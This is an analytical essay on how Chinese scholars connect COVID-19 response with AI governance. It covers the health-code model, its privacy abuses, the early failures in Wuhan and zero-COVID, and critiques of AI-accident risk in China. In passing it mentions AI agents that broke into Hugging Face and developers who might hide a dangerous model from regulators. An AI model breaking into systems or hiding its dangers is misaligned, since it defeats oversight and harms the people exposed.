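The national emergency plan covers AI without mentioning COVID-19, but some Chinese scholars connect the two. In 2020 and 2021, when China had far fewer infections than most large countries, they presented its response as a model for government in an age of AI. The fullest version of this argument is *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021), a report from Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua's launch notice lists Yu Yang, an assistant professor at the university, as the author, so the argument is Yu's and not necessarily Xue's.

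Yu Yang's report is about governing with AI, specifically how officials and companies worked together to use AI to fight COVID. It barely covers how officials should restrain a dangerous AI system.

### Who decides and who builds

Yu Yang writes that government departments lacked the engineers and computers to trace infections, which required analysing the movements of hundreds of millions of people. Technology companies had both, but no authority to tell anyone to stay at home. Yu Yang thinks the government could not have bought the help it needed through ordinary purchasing, because officials often can't tell which public problems a computer could solve, and so don't know what to ask for.

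Yu Yang calls the arrangement that did close it "integrative coordination governance". Companies and non-governmental organisations look for problems that AI could help with and propose solutions. Government bodies alone decide whether to adopt them. The two sides then divide the work as on an assembly line, with officials granting approvals and mobilising staff while companies do the computing. "Hub units", liaison offices inside governments, companies and other organisations, pass requests and results between them.

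The Party committee's office in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, was one such hub. It was the contact point for Alibaba's engineers while they built the district's health code, and Yu Yang writes that its officials in effect became "product managers". A civil servant was the code's chief author, and the office owns the intellectual property in it.

The model needs many AI companies and organisations with their own technical teams, a government that understands AI and is used to working with such companies, and hub units to connect them. All of this has to exist before the emergency. Yu Yang adds that such governments are more common where AI companies thrive, as in Beijing and Hangzhou. By this account, a poor province would struggle to copy the model, and a poor country would struggle even more.

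Yu Yang says companies helped, often at their own expense, because they need the trust of officials and the public. They depend on personal data and work in new fields that the state could close to them at any moment. Face-recognition companies, for example, could show that a controversial technology was useful by adapting it to measure temperatures in stations.

This help was less voluntary than Yu Yang suggests. Cong points out in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* that the government had made every organisation, including technology companies, responsible for epidemic control. The trust that companies earned also didn't protect them for long. Ant's payment app, Alipay, carried the Hangzhou health code, and regulators halted Ant's share sale about nine months after the code launched.

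### From a company chat to a national system

The health code is Yu Yang's main evidence that companies can spot a public need and officials can act on it quickly.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 January | In a group chat, a member of an Alipay team suggests replacing manual temperature checks in subway stations with online reporting. The team starts work that day. |
| 31 January | The team launches a health check-in system, the prototype of the code. |
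| 4 February | Yuhang district calls for a digital solution and approves the project. |
| 5 February | The district's health code goes live. |
| 6 February | A team at Hangzhou's police bureau begins to coordinate and improve the design. |
| 11 February | Hangzhou launches the code across the city. |

In two weeks, an idea in a chat had become a requirement for a city of more than 10 million people. China Daily's *Hangzhou health QR code system to be promoted national wide* (2020) reports that the city required residents and visitors to apply online and let only people with a green code travel around. A yellow code normally meant seven days of quarantine, and a red code meant 14. In *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (2022), the legal scholar Zhang Xiaohan found that all 31 provincial governments adopted health codes within 39 days.

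Other accounts give officials a larger role at the start. *The Health Code's 'Long March'* (Yun, 2020), told from the perspective of Alibaba's engineers, says Yuhang district organised three Alibaba-linked teams on 3 February and Hangzhou's Party secretary proposed a city platform three days later. It says the district's code went live early on 7 February, two days later than in the Tsinghua report, and 269,000 people registered within 24 hours. EqualOcean's *Are You Qualified to Leave Your Neighborhood?* also says the district asked for the system, while HKU's *Health QR Code* credits a team organised by the Hangzhou police rather than the technology companies.

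Some of these accounts may describe different stages, since the check-in tool, the district code and the city code were separate products. But the order of events matters to Yu Yang's theory. If the district asked first, the code is good evidence that officials and engineers can build something fast together, but weaker evidence that companies find public needs that officials miss. Yun, writing from Alibaba's side, had little reason to play down the company's initiative, so the statement that the district organised the work deserves some weight, although Yun may have left out the chat.

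CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker* attributes the health code's fast rollout partly to fierce competition between Alibaba and Tencent, which built its own code in Shenzhen at the same time. A country with one dominant company might not have moved so fast, even with good hub units.

### Speed and transfer

Yu Yang claims three strengths for the model: agility, the transfer of skills between issues, and "algorithmic thinking".

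Agility here means noticing a need, building a tool and getting it approved within days. Xue's "agile governance" is different and refers to rules for AI itself that can be made quickly and revised. Like Hangzhou, the city of Ganzhou in Jiangxi province moved fast. It proposed an epidemic platform on 28 January and had it running three days later.

According to Yun, engineers working on the code in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, wrote the rules for low-risk areas in four hours and those for medium-risk areas in 12. For high-risk areas, they listed essential workers who could go out instead of writing general rules. They also had to settle awkward cases, such as whether a suspected infection in an apartment complex should turn every resident's code red. The teams had hours to make these decisions, which concerned people's liberty as much as technology.

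Good evidence shows that tools built for one purpose can be adapted to another. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese NGO, already published pollution data on maps, and by 27 January it had used the same approach to map infections by district. ByteDance had run livestreams to help poor farmers sell their produce, and it adapted them for farmers in Hubei. Such reuse is quick and cheap, and it can outlast the emergency. *As Chinese Authorities Expand Use of Health Tracking Apps, Privacy Concerns Grow* (Horwitz and Goh, 2020) reported in May 2020 that local authorities were already devising new uses for the health code.

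### Does pooling five samples multiply capacity by five?

Yu Yang illustrates algorithmic thinking, which means treating a public problem as a computing problem, with testing in Beijing during the June 2020 outbreak. Five people shared one test. A negative result cleared all five, and after a positive result each person took a separate test. Yu Yang writes that this can raise capacity fivefold because most people are not infected.

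The true gain depends on how many people are infected. Let p be the infection rate, and suppose that one person's infection doesn't make another's in the same group more likely. The shared test costs each person one fifth of a test. All five are clear with probability (1 − p)^5, so the group needs retesting with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, and retesting costs one more test per person. The expected number of tests per person is therefore:

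1/5 + 1 − (1 − p)^5

Dividing 1 by this number gives the gain over testing everyone separately.

| Infection rate | Expected tests for 1,000 people | Gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 205 | 4.9-fold |
| 1% | 249 | 4.0-fold |
| 5% | 426 | 2.3-fold |
| 10% | 610 | 1.6-fold |

Above an infection rate of about 27.5 percent, pooling takes more tests than testing each person separately. Pooling saves somewhat more tests if infected people tend to be in the same group, as when a family tests together, because fewer groups then need a second round. Mixing samples also dilutes them, so a laboratory may miss a weak infection, and the formula doesn't account for this.

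Yu Yang's figure was almost exactly right for Beijing, a city of more than 20 million people that found only a few hundred cases in that outbreak. It is wrong as a general rule because pooling helps least when infections are common, which is often when tests are scarcest.

The example also does little to support the wider theory, since officials can evidently think algorithmically without integrative coordination governance. The American economist Robert Dorfman described the method in 1943 as a way to screen army recruits for syphilis, long before anyone could use AI for it. Yu Yang says the health authorities applied it in Beijing and mentions no technology company.

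### Other Chinese authors who drew the lesson

Shen Yi, who directs a centre on cyberspace governance at Fudan University, had reached a similar conclusion in July 2020 but gave the state the main role. In *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍* (2020), an essay for the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*, he predicted that AI and big data would merge deeply with countries' systems of government, and that this "intelligent digital governance" would be a basic feature of the post-pandemic world.

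Shen based his argument on a comparison with the United States, which led the world in information technology but had 26 percent of confirmed COVID-19 cases and 23 percent of deaths, with less than 5 percent of the world's population. He concluded that inventions only make better government possible, and that sovereign states determine whether it happens. The figures support his point that technology is not enough, but they don't show that the health code explains China's better results, because China also closed its borders and locked down cities.

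Shen was more open than Yu Yang about the drawbacks. China's code drew on central records of where phones had been, while European designers preferred apps that exchanged random numbers by Bluetooth and kept much less information in one place. Shen thought the Europeans gave up some effectiveness to protect privacy, and the Chinese method created new problems for data security. He asked how to stop such tools from intruding deeply into private life but didn't propose an answer.

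Zeng Yi, the scientist who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction, spoke at the launch of the Tsinghua report. He said China's technological exploration and governance could benefit healthcare in the rest of the world. SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, made a broader case in its white paper on the post-pandemic era. One chapter treats intelligent platforms as a way to transform policy and government. SenseTime sells such systems, and Yu Yang uses its temperature scanners as an example, so the company had an obvious interest in this reading of the pandemic.

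### Privacy and unexplained colours

Yu Yang treats privacy mainly as a reason for companies to seek trust, but critics looked at what the health code did with people's data. *The New York Times* examined the software in early 2020, in an investigation that also ran in The Irish Times as *Coronavirus*. Once a user granted access to personal data, a function named "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" sent the person's location and an identifying number to a server. Scans at checkpoints also appeared to transmit locations, which could let the authorities track people's movements over time. Ant's general counsel replied that developers on its platform had to obtain users' consent, and that such cooperation with governments was common around the world.

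Chinese law allows the authorities to collect personal information without consent in a health emergency, but they must still tell people what they are doing with it. Zhang Xiaohan found that 15 of the local health codes had no privacy notice in October 2021, more than a year and a half after the rollout. Some provinces had copied Shanghai's notice, including the wrong date. Beijing and Shanghai required a face scan, although the codes in Hangzhou and Wuhan worked without one. Most provinces set no date for deleting the data. The risk of keeping it became clear in December 2020, when the photographs, identity numbers and test results of about 70 celebrities leaked from Beijing's system and were put up for sale online.

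People with a yellow or red code often couldn't find out why. By 24 February 2020, more than 50 million people in Zhejiang province had signed up, and 98.2 percent of their codes were green, which left about 900,000 people under restrictions. One of them, Leon Lei, saw his code turn red the day before he was due back at work in Hangzhou, and he knew of no clear way to turn it green. Ant declined to explain the system and said government departments set the rules and controlled the data. The assembly line that Yu Yang admires can therefore leave people with nobody to appeal to, because the company running the software doesn't make the rules and the guard at the station sees only the code's colour.

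Cong points out that a single code was almost impossible to prove wrong, because the colour expressed an estimated risk, not a recorded contact with an infected person. It might have been reasonable to isolate someone with a red code even if they never fell ill. To judge the system, researchers would have to compare many codes with later infections, but Cong found no such study, nor any assessment before the launch. China also used lockdowns and neighbourhood checks, so researchers can't tell from its low case numbers in 2020 how much the code contributed.

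Haiqing Yu's *Living in the era of codes* (2022) retells a story from Chinese social media that shows how crude the health codes' risk estimates could be. Bad weather forced a flight bound for Lhasa to land in Chengdu, a high-risk area where every passenger's code would have changed colour. The captain told the passengers to leave their phones off at Chengdu airport so that the system would have no record of them there. They did, and their codes stayed green. The story may be embellished, but the weakness is real, because the system estimated people's risk partly from where their phones had been.

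Defenders of the code can point to its popularity. Zhang Xiaohan cites a *People's Daily* survey of July 2020 in which 5,928 people gave it an average score of 8.49 out of 10. The result is believable for that summer, even though a Party newspaper is not a neutral pollster, because many people would have compared the code with being shut in at home. Officials also fixed some faults. Older people without smartphones had been turned away from buses and banks, and the authorities changed their policies after a public outcry. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* mentions functions that let people manage a relative's code.

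### Red codes in Zhengzhou

The most serious misuse came in 2022, after several small rural banks in Henan province blocked withdrawals and depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Some told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. The red codes meant they could no longer move about freely.

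Zhengzhou's discipline authorities announced an investigation on 17 June (Cao, 2022, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*). Five days later they said they had punished five officials for deliberately turning depositors' health codes red. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) puts the number of people affected in the thousands, while Zhang Xiaohan puts it at more than a thousand.

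The central government replied at a press conference on 24 June (China's State Council, 2022). A reporter from *Southern Metropolis Daily* asked what the code was for and whether the affair might damage public trust in epidemic policy. Lei Zhenglong, a disease-control official at the National Health Commission, answered that local governments must not widen the code's use without authority and must never change anyone's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. He defended the code as an important tool for finding people at risk, but didn't address the question about trust.

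Although the rule was clear, it seemed to have failed again two weeks later. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors had received red codes. Many said their codes turned green immediately after they called a city hotline, which is hard to explain if the colour reflected a risk of infection.

The state punished officials within weeks, which supporters of the code can cite as evidence that it corrected the abuse. But it did so only after the depositors made the abuse public, and the Party's own discipline body judged the case. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, didn't stop the officials, though *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* treats it as part of the central government's response to the code's privacy problems. China has no independent data protection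 authority that the depositors could have turned to.

Officials in Zhengzhou chose the result they wanted; the algorithm did not malfunction. In Yu Yang's model, the state keeps every decision, so nobody else involved has the power to refuse. Technical skill and good coordination would have made the misuse easier.

### The missing premise about AI itself

The Tsinghua report describes the use of AI to solve public problems, and Yu Yang doesn't claim it shows that China can keep dangerous AI under control. The report ends by offering the model for further discussion in "the design of governance structures in the era of AI". At the launch, Gong Ke, the president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, came closer to the regulation of AI when he asked researchers to apply principles of AI governance to data, algorithms and computing.

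The argument would also have to assume that companies will cooperate just as readily when the danger is their own product, and that officials can check what the companies tell them.

The health code doesn't test the first half of this premise. Ant had much to gain from helping, since the code brought it goodwill and gave millions of people a reason to open its app. But a developer that tells the government its new model can help make a pathogen may lose months of sales. Yu Yang sees the wish for official trust as the companies' main motive. That wish could lead the developer to report the danger to seem responsible, or to hide it to avoid seeming dangerous.

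The second half conflicts with Yu Yang's starting point. If governments can't develop AI themselves and depend on companies to tell them what it can do, they will struggle to dispute a company's claim that its model is safe. Keeping the final decision does little good if officials see only the evidence the developer selects.

Hub units are the part of the governance model most likely to help, because an engineer who finds an alarming result needs to know which official to call, and that official needs to understand the result. But in 2020 these offices proved that they could get a product approved quickly. With a dangerous AI model, they would often have to delay a launch that both the company and the local government want. A case in which a developer voluntarily reported a problem with its own AI model, and officials verified it and delayed the release, would support the missing premise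 much better than the health code does.

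## COVID read as a warning about late reporting and excessive control

Critics of China's COVID response start their account in late December 2019, when officials in Wuhan kept a dangerous discovery largely to themselves. Scholars who admire the health code usually start a month later, after the government had admitted that the new virus was spreading between people. The critics also look at 2022, when officials in many cities confined healthy people for weeks to stop small outbreaks. In their reading, the Chinese state tends to learn of a danger late and then struggles to moderate its response.

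### What officials in Wuhan knew

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan report a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities. |
| 30 December | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates about the cases. Gao Fu, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), learns of them from WeChat groups. |
| 31 December | Wuhan's officials decide to close the Huanan seafood market, and a national team of experts travels to the city. |
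| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand Li. |
| 11 to 18 January | Wuhan's health commission reports no new cases. |
| 20 January | The government acknowledges that the virus spreads between people. |

According to Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Wuhan's officials already had clinical and epidemiological findings at the end of December, and laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had sequenced the virus's genome. Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks officials and experts misread this evidence. They assumed that people were catching the disease from animals at the market, gave too little weight to signs of human-to-human transmission, and did not warn the public when a warning would have helped most. Part of the delay was therefore an honest mistake. More openness might have corrected it sooner but would not have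 prevented it.

The treatment of doctors is harder to excuse. Li had told his classmates about seven patients with an illness that looked like SARS. The police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information, and he died of COVID-19 in February. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after a national investigation. Managers at the same hospital rebuked Ai Fen, who ran its emergency department, for sharing a patient's test result. Yang writes that neither doctor fully understood the outbreak at the time, but he considers their cases important because they show that the authorities put stability and control of the story ahead of openness.

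The week without new cases coincided with the annual political meetings in Wuhan. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021), based partly on nine interviews with health experts and medical workers, reports that the Chinese experts agreed this was because officials wanted to avoid instability during the meetings.

Much of the pressure to change course came from outside the city. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen saw the risk of human-to-human transmission fairly early, and visiting specialists from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions about individual cases. In mid-January, Thailand and Japan found infected travellers, which made it much harder to believe that the outbreak was small and local.

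### Why the reporting network failed

China had built a reporting network after SARS to prevent late reporting. Since 2004, hospitals had been able to report infectious diseases online to the national CDC and the health ministry without going through provincial officials. The network covered 97 percent of hospitals and 89 percent of township clinics. Staff had to report a public health emergency within two hours. From 2008, software searched the data for unusual patterns, and it detected all 30 outbreaks of dengue fever between 2009 and 2012.

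Officials trusted this system. In March 2019 Gao said he was "very confident" that an event like SARS would not happen again. That July the National Health Commission rehearsed its response to an imported infectious disease, and Hubei province held a drill for the coronavirus MERS before hosting an international military sports event.

In December, however, Wuhan's doctors apparently reported to local health officials instead of using the network. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* offers several explanations. Public hospitals depend on good relations with local health authorities, and a doctor who reported directly to Beijing might seem to be bypassing them. Some doctors had little training in the system, and others may have hesitated to report a disease they couldn't identify. The article also quotes Yang's view that local authorities chose not to use the network because they hoped to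 resolve the problem within the province.

The network let doctors report directly to Beijing but didn't change who controlled their careers. In practice, local CDCs also answered to local health commissions and governments. Yang compares the network to the Maginot Line, the French border defences that the German army went around in 1940.

The delay was still shorter than the one in 2003. China mobilised nationally against SARS about four months after the first cases, but against COVID-19 less than a month after doctors reported the cluster. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* attributes this partly to better communications, including the informal WeChat groups through which Gao heard the news. But COVID-19 spread much more easily than SARS, so even a few lost weeks did great damage.

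### A diagnosis from Xue Lan and colleagues

Some Chinese scholars criticised the system in print while zero-COVID was still in force. *Public Health Emergency Command System of China* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared the responses to SARS, the 2009 H1N1 influenza and COVID-19. Its lead author, Xue Lan, also developed the idea of agile governance for AI, and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council.

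The paper focuses on how the state commands an emergency. The health ministry can't give orders to ministries of equal rank, so in 2009 China created the Joint Prevention and Control Mechanism. The health ministry led eight working groups on subjects such as ports, medical care, publicity and animal health. The groups involved 33 departments, later 38. The members met regularly to judge how the epidemic was developing, agree on measures and inspect local work. An expert committee advised them.

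The State Council used the mechanism again in January 2020, with 32 departments under the National Health Commission. On 25 January the Party leadership added a central leading group with higher authority. The account by Xue and colleagues shows that officials had already tested the mechanism in a milder epidemic, although ChinaTalk's *How China's Preparing for the Next Pandemic* describes it as a creation of the COVID period.

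Xue and colleagues credit this arrangement with great achievements against COVID-19, but they find four weaknesses.

- Too much centralisation makes local governments less willing to take responsibility, and they respond slowly when an emergency begins.
- The mechanism had no clear place in law. It started with each epidemic and ended with it, so experience was easily lost.
- The response was expensive and adjusted too slowly as the epidemic changed.
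- Experts had no dependable way to share information or take part in decisions.

They also describe how prevention declined between the two epidemics. From 2010 to 2018, disease-control centres lost 3.9 percent of their staff and 10.8 percent of their doctors, while the staff of general hospitals grew by 64.3 percent.

Yang appears to disagree with Xue and colleagues about the relationship between Beijing and the provinces. Yang stresses that local governments had enough control to stop bad news from leaving their areas, while Xue and colleagues think Beijing held too much power. Both can be right, because a local government may control information without feeling free to act on it. Wuhan's mayor, for example, said on state television on 27 January 2020 that he could release information about the epidemic only after receiving authorisation.

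The paper recommends that the central government concentrate on mobilisation and questions of principle, and leave specific decisions to people closer to the outbreak. It also recommends a clear legal basis for the mechanism, a national pool of experts and less administrative interference in their advice. These organisational changes would help an official who wanted to act early, but would do less to stop one who wanted to hide an outbreak.

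The paper doesn't apply any of this to AI. Its call for measures that officials can adjust quickly resembles Xue's later argument for revisable AI rules, but the connection is an inference from the two texts.

### How zero-COVID rewarded overreach

Once the leadership had committed to suppressing every outbreak, an outbreak could end a local official's career. In December 2021, for example, the Party's discipline authorities announced that they had punished 26 officials in Xi'an for not being rigorous enough. Being too strict was less risky, although some officials were punished for it, including the five in Zhengzhou who misused health codes.

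An example with invented numbers shows how this produces too much control. Suppose a lockdown would cost a county's residents 10 million yuan, and an outbreak, which the lockdown would certainly prevent, would cost them 100 million. The residents gain from the lockdown only if the chance of an outbreak is above 10 percent. Suppose also that the county's Party secretary loses one point of career standing for an unnecessary lockdown and 50 for an outbreak. He gains from the lockdown whenever the chance is above 2 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, he will order a lockdown that leaves the residents worse off on average.

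In Wuhan in December 2019, officials had faced the opposite incentives. An official who raised the alarm before the political meetings was sure to cause trouble, while one who stayed silent would face no consequences if the outbreak faded away. Concealment and overreach can both come from officials who fear their superiors more than they fear harming the public.

Some COVID measures were extreme. ChinaTalk lists mass transfers to quarantine centres, citywide lockdowns that lasted weeks, and cases of officials sealing people in their homes or welding doors shut. In November 2022, a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, a city that had been under restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed that barriers had delayed the rescue, though the authorities denied this. The fire set off that month's protests. The policy was also expensive, with Guangdong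 province alone reporting that it spent about 71 billion yuan on epidemic control in 2022.

Zero-COVID did keep deaths very low for almost three years, while millions died in other countries. In 2021, Xue and colleagues accepted that the policy had broken chains of transmission but warned that it faced "diminishing returns" in epidemiology, politics, the economy and diplomacy. New variants kept appearing, and even vaccination could not eradicate the virus.

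The leadership did not use the time after this warning to prepare an orderly exit. Xi was still defending the policy at the Party congress in October 2022, and the government dropped most controls on 7 December, at the start of winter. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. ChinaTalk points out that China had also declined to use the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines. By late January, according to the CDC's chief epidemiologist, about 80 percent of the population had caught the virus.

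The government reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. Their estimate is uncertain because it relies on obituaries from a few universities and on internet searches, but the official count left out people who died at home.

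### What the new laws changed

Reform began early and then stalled. In October 2020 the National Health Commission published a draft revision of the Infectious Disease Law that included protection for people who report outbreaks, but the cabinet did not approve a draft until July 2023. Yang blames the delay on a crowded legislative programme and rules that kept changing with the epidemic. He also argues that the state found it hard to examine its early mistakes while the legitimacy of zero-COVID depended on presenting its response as a success.

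The legislature approved the revised Infectious Disease Law in April 2025 and a new Public Health Emergency Response Law that September. ChinaTalk has examined what the laws require and where they remain vague.

| Problem during COVID-19 | What the law now provides | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Hospitals and local CDCs must report suspected outbreaks and clusters of unknown illness within two hours | Exactly what they have to report |
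| Punishment of doctors | The law protects people who report in good faith, even if they are wrong, and penalises anyone who obstructs a report | What counts as good faith |
| Waiting for a diagnosis | Officials may treat a sudden outbreak of unknown origin as a Class A disease, the category with the strongest powers | Whether local officials will risk a false alarm |
| Misuse of personal data | Authorities may not collect more data than they need, and may use it only for disease control | How strictly anyone will enforce this |
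| Harsh lockdowns | Local governments must provide food, water and medical care, and people may complain about excessive measures | How officials will handle complaints |

The power to act before scientists have identified a disease may be the most useful change. The strongest legal measures used to require that a disease be officially classified, and COVID-19 was not classified until 20 January 2020. County and city governments can now issue warnings and begin an emergency response themselves, much as Xue and colleagues had recommended. The laws also give the Joint Prevention and Control Mechanism the legal status those researchers wanted for it.

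A rule similar to the two-hour deadline existed before the pandemic and failed in Wuhan, so the deadline is a smaller change than it seems. Its value depends on protection for people who report. ChinaTalk gives early reporting a C-minus, one of its lowest grades, and its author writes that he would still feel uneasy about raising an alarm if he were a doctor in China.

The government has also tried to make an outbreak harder to hide. Under rules issued in late 2025, officials must monitor patient numbers at fever clinics, public complaints and online sales of medicine, as well as confirmed cases. The public can report suspicious illness through hotlines and WeChat, and since February 2026 the first person to report a major outbreak can receive a reward. If a local health office suppressed a report, some of these signals might still reach Beijing.

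### Why Yang remains cautious

Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan, because it has a stronger national disease-control agency, better surveillance and clearer powers. But he argues that reform has left the political causes of the early failure in place. Local leaders still have reasons to contain bad news, and health officials still work under Party committees that care about stability and the official story.

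Yang traces this gap to Xi's speeches of February 2020. Xi admitted that some places had responded with confusion and even reversed policies within a day. He then called on officials to repair weak links, close loopholes and strengthen capacity. Yang thinks this treated a problem of political incentives as a list of technical repairs.

*Legitimizing Postcrisis Policy Change*, a study of SARS, the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and H1N1, found that major reform followed when Chinese leaders acknowledged the crisis, admitted that the existing system had failed and made specific proposals. The study doesn't cover COVID-19, but its findings fit Yang's account fairly well. Xi admitted weaknesses in laws, hospitals and disease control, and those areas changed, but officials still have political reasons to stay silent, a problem he did not admit.

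Defenders of the reforms can reply that no law removes political incentives entirely, and that officials in democracies also hide embarrassing news. They can add that rewards and extra sources of information change what an official gains by keeping quiet. Yang accepts that the reforms reduce the risk, but he has doubts about the first uncertain days, when an official has to report something alarming that may turn out to be nothing. Drills can't show whether officials would report it, because reporting an outbreak in a drill doesn't put their careers at risk.

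### Drexel and Kelley on AI accidents

Yang writes only about disease, but Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, applied similar criticism to AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They argued that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China", even though the United States then led in the most advanced systems.

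Drexel and Kelley were thinking more of accidents than of superintelligence. Their examples include the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in share value, and an experiment in which researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. They then give several reasons to expect worse in China.

- Censorship produces "disaster amnesia". The public soon forgets accidents, so it can't press for better safety.
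- The public and the technology industry are unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected more benefit than risk, against 35 percent of Americans.
- China is trying to catch up, and challengers often take more risks than leaders do.
- Officials hide bad news to protect their careers, so small accidents grow.

COVID-19 supports the last of these reasons. Drexel and Kelley list Wuhan with the famine of 1959 to 1961, the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in the 1990s, and SARS. They say that seven million people had left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged human-to-human transmission. They also raise the possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory. This is unproven, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

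They anticipate the objection that China regulates AI, and answer that its rules mainly keep companies obedient and competitive. They also expect some readers to say that Chinese models are less dangerous because they are less capable, and reply that developers can copy foreign models and remove the safety features.

Yang's evidence supports this argument's claim about careers, because Wuhan had the technology to report quickly and officials still kept the news local. But it fits poorly with the claim about disaster amnesia. Chinese leaders remembered SARS well, spent heavily to prevent a repeat and rehearsed for a similar disease months before one appeared. The Chinese public may forget accidents that the state remembers, but the state's memory matters more for regulation.

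The survey is also weak evidence that censorship explains optimism about AI. Respondents in India were nearly as optimistic as those in China, and India has a much more open press. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with a better life.

Another difficulty is that Drexel and Kelley list Chinese disasters at length without systematically comparing them with disasters elsewhere, so the list can't show how much of the danger comes from authoritarian rule. They accept that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging AI failures, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later belonged to an American company. Their argument is therefore stronger on what would happen after an accident in China than on where an accident is most likely.

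They also underestimated Chinese concern about AI. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, from the same year, Kelley said relatively few people in China were warning of the dangers, and Drexel thought those who did seemed peripheral. This was a reasonable impression at the time, but by August 2024 Sheehan found that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities. Kelley's other point has held up better. She noted that the authorities had harassed and detained people who raised the alarm about COVID-19, SARS and contaminated blood, which would discourage an engineer from reporting a dangerous model. The new protection for doctors covers reports of disease, so it would not help that engineer.

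The essay uses the pandemic only as a warning about concealment and doesn't mention lockdowns or the end of zero-COVID. Singer and Sheehan's brief comparison of zero-COVID with the technology crackdown comes closer to the warning about excessive control.

### Later versions and Chinese views

Drexel repeated the argument in two longer reports. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers, defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response and causes large losses of life or economic strength. It finds an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China, citing Beijing's haste, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents.

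CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls China's poor safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI. In their 2023 essay, Drexel and Kelley had recommended global safety standards, limits on the flow of dangerous research to China, and worldwide monitoring of advanced laboratories. The 2025 report still supports some diplomacy on safety, but it expects little from agreements with Beijing and wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

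That advice conflicts with a claim in the original essay. If countries that are behind take more risks to catch up, a larger American lead could make Chinese developers less careful. That lead might still reduce total danger if other countries adopted safer American systems instead of Chinese ones, but *Promethean Rivalry* would have to show that this benefit outweighs the added pressure on China.

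Some Chinese writers discuss the same subjects without replying to Drexel and Kelley. A deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote in Global Times (2026) about avoiding a "Chernobyl moment" in AI. Drexel and Kelley also begin with Chernobyl, as an example of how authoritarian governments make accidents worse. The deputy director treats such an accident as a danger for every country and warns that safety rules could become new technical barriers.

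His proposals nevertheless deal with concealment. He doesn't think companies should be the only judges of their own models, and recommends outside evaluation, spot checks by regulators and compulsory filing for major models. He also wants published safety reports for the most capable models, and wants the authorities to establish quickly who was responsible after a serious accident. These measures would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result from the government. They would be less effective if a local government hid the result from Beijing to protect an important company, which is closer to what happened in Wuhan.

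An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, answers foreign critics more generally by arguing that countries now compete over how to define AI risk, which helps explain why shared warnings produce so little cooperation. A supporter of this view could say that Drexel and Kelley define the risk so that China is the problem and American leadership is the solution. That is a fair reason to examine their evidence closely, but it doesn't answer their point about officials who hide bad news.

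The nearest Chinese counterpart to that point is spread across two of Xue's texts. In 2021 he and his colleagues described a command system that responded slowly at the start of an epidemic and gave experts too little access to information. The 2024 *Science* article he co-wrote calls for incident reports and whistleblower protection in AI. Neither text connects epidemic response with AI.

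## Whether pandemic experience carries over to AI

Xue's two texts are not unusual in leaving the pandemic out of the discussion of AI. Four Chinese texts on AI emergencies never mention COVID-19: the national emergency plan of 2025, the preface and five principles of TC260's framework 3.0, Xue's *People's Daily* interview of July 2026, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues on frontier safety policies. The plan does list infectious diseases among the things officials should monitor, and Zhang and colleagues name epidemics beside natural disasters and cyberattacks. Their paper comes closest to the pandemic when it supports the principle that emergency management begins with prevention by citing an August 2021 article by Xue and Shen Hua on China's emergency system.

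The finding applies only to these four texts, which are a small sample. Yu Yang and Shen Yi did cite COVID-19, but they were writing about AI as a tool of government.

Writers who treat AI as a danger often compare it to disasters other than COVID-19. Zhang and colleagues use fires and earthquakes. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, builds a theory of safety limits around an AI "Chernobyl accident", and the scientists who met in London in April 2026 also cited Chernobyl. A reactor accident has a site, an operator and a design that investigators can examine afterwards, so it is a good comparison for a laboratory that loses control of its own system. It works less well for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, which is more like an epidemic. Chinese writers may also avoid COVID-19 because it is politically awkward, so their silence doesn't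 show that they find the comparison useless.

### Xue Lan on public health and past experience

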